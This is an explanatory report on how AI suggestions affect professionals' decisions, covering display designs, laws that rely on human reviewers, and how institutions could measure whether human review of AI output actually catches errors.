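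They also remembered more, scoring 34% against 14% on a later question about the same fact. A replication confirmed both results. In two companion experiments, the AI also named the right meal, either immediately or after people had answered. Those participants chose better with the AI's help but learned no more than people without it.

The AI in these experiments was always right, so they can't show whether giving people evidence without a verdict protects them from the AI's errors. The task was also easy to solve from the hint, since someone who reads that avocados are fatty only has to look for the avocado.

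Mastrianni and colleagues tested showing clinicians evidence without a recommendation. One display summarised the patient's findings and flagged abnormal ones, and another added the recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone as with no AI (plausible range 0.79 to 1.98), and 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation (1.21 to 2.70). The difference between the two displays could be chance, so the trial does not show whether the summary is enough or clinicians also need the recommendation.

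The strongest evidence from clinicians is about how the AI's output is worded. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI's output was a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased.

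This is consistent with the evidence from Kentucky, where a recommendation changed bail decisions even though it gave judges no new information about the defendant. But people who disregard a biased flag might also disregard a useful one, and a flag that never changes a decision has no benefit.

A less drastic design still shows the AI's verdict but adds reasons it might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which these counter-explanations reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. It proposes showing them when a user's trust is high.

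### Confidence levels and ranges

Showing an AI's confidence level is meant to help professionals decide how much weight to give its suggestion. In Buçinca's experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low, but this made no reliable difference.

Even perfectly honest percentages can mislead. An AI is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the patients to whom it assigns a 60% probability are ill. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that calibration does not guarantee good decisions when the person has evidence too. An invented example shows why. Suppose a doctor should treat any patient who is more likely ill than not, and there are 100 patients in each of these four groups:

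| | AI displays 40% | AI displays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor worried | 70 ill | 45 ill |
| Doctor not worried | 10 ill | 75 ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it rates at 40% are ill, as are 120 of the 200 it rates at 60%. The doctor's worry is also a good sign of illness on average. Yet a worried doctor should treat the patients rated at 40% and not those rated at 60%. A doctor who sensibly becomes more willing to treat as the AI's percentage rises will make avoidable mistakes. The example is extreme, but the chest X-ray study found a milder version of the problem where the AI's evidence overlapped with the radiologist's.

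A range makes a suggestion look less precise and leaves more of the decision to the professional. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) discusses a method that replaces the AI's best answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For essay marks, developers could compare the AI's marks with agreed ones, find the distance that covers 90% of its errors, and show a range extending that far on either side of the AI's mark.

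The 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose the range contains the right mark for 95% of 900 ordinary essays but only 45% of 100 very good or very weak ones. The total is 855 + 45 = 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, but the range is wrong for most of the unusual essays. Since language models tend to mark strong work harshly and weak work leniently, errors could well be concentrated in those essays.

A set of answers can also look complete, which may be why the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment so often accepted wrong diagnoses from GPT-4's lists of five. But those lists had no guaranteed accuracy, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about ranges that have such a guarantee.

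### Showing the suggestion only in some cases

A suggestion can't anchor someone who never sees it, so a system could display it only where it is likely to help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser. It implies that showing the advice changes accuracy by

(1 − h) × a × r − h × (1 − a) × w

Here h is the chance that the person is right alone, and a is the chance that the AI is right. A person who would be wrong alone accepts correct advice with probability r, and one who would be right alone accepts wrong advice with probability w. Suppose r is 0.6, w is 0.3 and the AI is right 80% of the time. For a case that doctors get right 60% of the time, showing the advice corrects a mistake 19.2% of the time and causes one 3.6% of the time, a net gain of about 16 percentage points. For a case they get right 90% of the time, showing the advice lowers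 accuracy by about half a point, so the system should withhold it. The calculation assumes that the doctor's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proves that when a system can reveal information only a limited number of times, the best policy is to reveal it when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold. In two user studies, people could do better when a learned rule of this kind determined when information appeared than when they chose for themselves. The advantage varied between tasks, possibly because people followed information less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

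Occasionally withholding AI advice may also make people more receptive to the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 lay people personal finance decisions. One group always received AI advice, while the other saw "No advice available" in two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice in the last two.

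Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted this later advice if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgment.

In the two decisions where one group saw no advice, the AI told the other group to choose an alternative, even if their first choice had been just as good. Confident people may therefore have tired of pointless contradiction rather than of advice itself. Accepting the later advice often meant swapping one good option for another, so higher acceptance does not by itself mean better decisions. People who think they understand finance may also differ from doctors or judges.

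A blank screen also gives the teacher information, but its meaning depends on the rule for withholding a mark. If software displays a mark only when it differs from the teacher's by two or more, a blank screen means that the two roughly agree. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) treats the absence of advice this way, as a recommendation to keep one's first judgment. If the software instead withholds marks when its confidence is low, a blank screen means that the case is hard and needs more care. A teacher who mistakes the second rule for the first will take too little care over hard cases.

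Designers can explain how software chooses which facts to show, but that makes it harder to design a good way of choosing them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses this kind of software. Simple methods work almost perfectly if people consider only the facts they see. If people also consider why the software showed them those facts, the best methods are more complex and may confuse people who consider only the facts.

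A system can avoid selective silence by never showing the suggestion and sending cases where the AI and the first person disagree to a second person, as in the screening and essay-scoring arrangements described earlier. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each person is right 75% of the time, the formulas in *Beyond AI advice* give this arrangement an accuracy of 86%, compared with 82.5% for showing the advice to one person, with the same acceptance rates as before. The arrangement needs a second opinion in 35% of cases. Those cases are probably harder than average, and the advantage disappears if the second person is right in fewer than about 64% of them.

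### Two essays, eight displays

Suppose a teacher marks two essays out of 10. The first is original but untidy and deserves an 8. The teacher would give it an 8 without the AI's help, but the AI's mark is 6. The second deserves a 5, which is the AI's mark, but the teacher working alone would give it a 7 because they would miss that two paragraphs don't answer the question. The AI's marks are within two points of the right mark for 90% of essays.

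| Design | Display for the first essay | Display for the second essay | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suggestion | 6 | 5 | The teacher's own oversights |
| Pause | The essay alone, then 6 | The essay alone, then 5 | Accepting a mark before thinking |
| On request | A button that reveals 6 | A button that reveals 5 | Anchoring when the teacher needs no help |
| Extra time | 6, low confidence, four minutes | 5, high confidence, one minute | Hurrying past the AI's likely mistakes |
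| Evidence without a mark | "Original argument; untidy structure" | "Paragraphs 3 and 4 don't answer the question" | Oversights, without a number to anchor on |
| Range | 4 to 8 | 3 to 7 | Treating the AI's mark as exact |
| Selective display | Nothing | 5 | Following the AI where it is weak |
| Never shown | Nothing; a colleague also marks the essay | Nothing; a colleague also marks the essay | Anchoring on the AI's mark |

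The range protects the first essay's grade because it includes the teacher's 8. But the range for the second essay includes the teacher's mistaken 7, so it gives the teacher no reason to reread. A teacher who has overlooked a problem also doesn't know to press the button. If the AI noticed the problem, the note about paragraphs 3 and 4 points straight to it, and the teacher can check it in a minute.

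Selective display works best for both essays, but only if the software can detect that it undervalues work like the first one. If it could also measure the size of the error, it could correct the mark and display an 8.

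## Laws and policies that rely on a human reviewer

Many rules let an institution use AI for a serious decision as long as a person checks the output. The reasoning is that a doctor, judge or teacher who can reject suggestions will reject the bad ones. The rules differ in how much the reviewer must do, and few require the institution to find out whether the review works.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, and Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular case and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

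Awareness may not protect reviewers much, since errors in the advice still lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

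These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in education and law enforcement, as National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

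### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The article may not apply if a human reviews the decision, so institutions have a reason to add a reviewer even if that person does very little.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the court reasoned, people would lose the protection that Article 22 of the GDPR was meant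 to give them.

The ruling concerned credit, but similar reasoning could apply to a school that almost always accepts the marks its software suggests. But it is difficult to prove that someone draws strongly on a score, because a lender who refuses nearly everyone with a poor score might have refused most of them anyway, just as judges in the Dane County bail trial would often have agreed with a recommendation they never saw.

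In October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly for breaking Article 22 by deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case did not test how much human review would have been enough.

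The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and generally allow automated decisions if people can learn about them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

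The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive information. An institution that uses such data for a significant automated decision needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. The quality of a doctor's review can therefore determine whether a hospital's decision is lawful.

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, says a reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the institution should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The ICO includes the awarding of grades among the matters that can make a decision significant. In mid-November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*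 (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO found that most employers using recruitment software believed a person was making the decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who is trained to review every candidate but only glances at those the software has coloured red before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated, even though a person clicked the button. Candidates whom the manager considers properly do receive a human decision, so the law can treat decisions made by the same person with the same tool differently.

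### A Wisconsin court's conditions for risk scores

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned it when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the report was unfair, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the method.

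The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It ruled that judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that would support the sentence without the score. Reports that contain a score must warn judges about its limits, including the secrecy of the method and concerns about bias against minorities.

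Requiring independent reasons gives the defendant a justification for the sentence that doesn't depend on the software, but it cannot show that the score had no influence. The judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but most of the lawyers in the dice experiment also dismissed their number, and higher rolls still led to longer sentences on average. The evidence for warnings is no stronger, since the warning tested in the COMPAS experiment made no reliable difference to accuracy.

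The court's rule is also hard to follow in practice. It lets judges use a low score to divert someone from prison but not a high one to send someone there. Virginia's legislature also wanted its score to keep some people out of prison without sending others there, but that does not seem to have happened.

### Software that a doctor can check for errors

In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because a clinician can review its suggestions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, interprets the four conditions that a 2016 law sets for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work with medical information, and must support a clinician's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations,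 so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms remains a regulated device no matter how carefully radiologists check its output. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results may be exempt, in which case the clinician's review replaces the regulator's.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, and by having the software flag missing or unusual patient data. The guidance also discusses automation bias, and it treats software for urgent decisions as a device because clinicians making those decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not explained which decisions are time-critical.

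The exemption depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. The FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not generally ask developers to show that clinicians catch errors. Clinicians may miss errors even when the explanation is clear, since the radiologists who read GPT-4's arguments do not seem to have checked them closely.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

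Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that people are generally unable to provide this oversight, so the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security about faulty tools and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

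Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public would then review the agency's case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The evidence on wrong suggestions supports the first part of this argument, but people can sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. The judges in Dane County must also have rejected many of their tool's mistakes, since it erred more often than they did and seeing its suggestions did not make their decisions significantly worse.

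Human review can also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. A defendant can tell a judge about a sick child, and an identifiable person has to answer for the decision. This case for human review is weaker, however, if the reviewer can blame the software, much as Albright thinks judges in Kentucky blamed the official recommendation.

The argument that human oversight legitimises bad tools is less convincing when a law has other safeguards. The AI Act presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after developers have met its other requirements. An institution could still point to its reviewer when something goes wrong, but having a reviewer would not excuse skipping those requirements.

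Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that people should monitor AI only where evidence shows they can prevent harm in that use, and objected that the AI Act ignored human error. The Act's final text names automation bias but does not require evidence that human oversight prevents harm. Walter's proposal is close to the first stage of Green's. The main difference is that Green would also give the public a say in whether to adopt the tool, because a well-supervised algorithm can still serve a policy that people reject.

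### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

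About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from an AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest saw recommendations from one that ignored both. The researchers told the two groups with an AI which kind they had, and warned the group with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the discriminatory one. The fairer AI, which had gender removed, reduced gender bias in their choices but not bias by nationality. Warning users did not reduce gender bias.

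The study is weaker evidence of deference than it sounds. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases with both AIs. Each choice had two options, so someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have matched its advice 50% of the time. The Commission's summaries, both from its EU Policy Lab, emphasise different parts of this result. *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that overseers largely ignored the advice, while *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they followed both AIs equally.

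An overall rate also can't show how people treated the recommendations that depended on gender. Both AIs used age, education, income and an interview score, so they would often have recommended the same applicant. A better test would include only the pairs of applicants on which the two AIs disagreed.

The participants also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI. In the researchers' tests, it correctly predicted applicants' performance about 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fairer one. Participants in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Giving people authority to reject a recommendation may achieve little if their employer rewards them for accepting it.

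### Why a procedure can seem fair without a real check

People tend to consider a machine's decision less fair than a human judge's. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether human review changes this. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a person, an algorithm, or a person who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

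Even when the reviewer did very little, human review eliminated the difference in perceived fairness among white and conservative participants, but only reduced it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

These ratings measure what observers think of a procedure. They don't measure whether the reviewer judged each case independently. Suppose two judges each approve 95 of 100 recommended sentences. One studies every file and changes the five recommendations that seem wrong. The other spends a few seconds on each recommendation and changes five at random. An observer who knows only that a judge made the final decision has no reason to rate one procedure as fairer than the other.

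Public confidence in courts is valuable, but it isn't evidence that a reviewer catches errors. If the public is satisfied with minimal scrutiny, a court that cares only about appearances has little reason to provide more.

### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Whether review works is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases. A reviewer who sees its suggestions is right with probability R when the AI is right and W when it is wrong. The reviewer's overall accuracy is

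p × R + (1 − p) × W

If the same person working without AI is right with probability Z, reviewing the AI's suggestions is better than working alone only when

p > (Z − W) ÷ (R − W)

The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment had an R of 0.823 and a W of 0.455. Nobody measured their accuracy without suggestions, but if it was 0.75, the threshold is 0.295 ÷ 0.368, or about 0.80. These radiologists would then do better without the AI if it is right less than 80% of the time.

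The threshold depends heavily on how accurate the radiologists are assumed to be without AI. It falls to 67% if they would be right 70% of the time alone, and rises to 94% if they would be right 80%. An institution that has never measured its staff's unaided accuracy can't know whether its AI is good enough to help them.

A human reviewer who serves as a safeguard should also do better than the AI would on its own. That requires

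p < W ÷ (W + 1 − R)

With the radiologists' figures, this limit is 0.455 ÷ 0.632, or 72%. The table shows what happens at three levels of AI accuracy:

| AI alone | Radiologist alone (assumed) | Radiologist reviewing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 75% | 74.9% |
| 90% | 75% | 78.6% |

On these figures, review is never the most accurate option. The radiologist alone is best when the AI is right less than 75% of the time, and the AI alone is best above that. When the AI is highly accurate, review is less accurate than the AI alone mainly because reviewers make errors on cases the AI got right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they correct errors in 4.6% of all cases and introduce new ones in 15.9%. To match that AI without catching more of its errors, they would have to be right in about 95% of the cases where it is right.

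The calculation assumes that R and W stay the same as the AI improves, though people would probably trust a better AI more. It also counts every error equally, but a reviewer who prevents a few disastrous mistakes may be worth having even if average accuracy falls. The numbers come from one small experiment with simulated suggestions, so they don't justify removing radiologists from hospitals. How well a human check works depends on R and W, which an institution can measure.

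### Evidence that an institution could collect

The override rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect. In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, thought that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The second condition is essential because a high rate of agreement may just mean that the AI is usually right. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer rejects only 2% of its suggestions.

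A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose an AI gives the wrong mark to 50 of 1,000 essays. A teacher who rejects exactly those 50 marks has an override rate of 5%, but so does a teacher who rejects 50 at random and catches, on average, only two or three of the wrong ones. If a school treated high agreement with the AI as a sign of laziness, its teachers could look diligent by changing a few marks for no reason.

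An institution can learn more by planting errors, which means mixing suggestions it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. A hospital whose AI errs in 2% of cases would need about 3,000 cases to see 60 real errors, but it could plant 60 much sooner. If reviewers caught 45 of the planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 63% to 84%.

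An institution that tests reviewers by planting errors in the AI's suggestions should use errors like those the AI really makes, ideally its own past mistakes. An absurd diagnosis would be too easy to catch. Planting many errors also makes reviewers warier than usual, so the test can overstate their vigilance. The institution also has to measure how often reviewers accept correct suggestions, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. To protect patients, the software has to reveal each error before anyone acts on it. Even with that safeguard, giving a judge a false risk score in a live case would be hard to justify, and a court would do better to use closed cases.

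Planted errors provide an estimate of W but not of Z. To find out whether review improves on unaided work, an institution has to hide the suggestion in some randomly chosen cases. The software can still record what it would have displayed, so the institution can compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 79%, it would need about 1,700 cases with the suggestion and 1,700 without. It would also need to repeat the comparison from time to time, because staff who use AI every day may become less accurate without it.

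Checking reviewers' decisions also requires knowing the right answers. A school can ask several careful markers to agree on a sample of essays within weeks. A screening service may have to wait years to learn which cancers it missed. Courts have the hardest task, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. They can still measure how often recommendations change judges' decisions by hiding the recommendations in randomly chosen cases, even when they can't tell which decisions were right.
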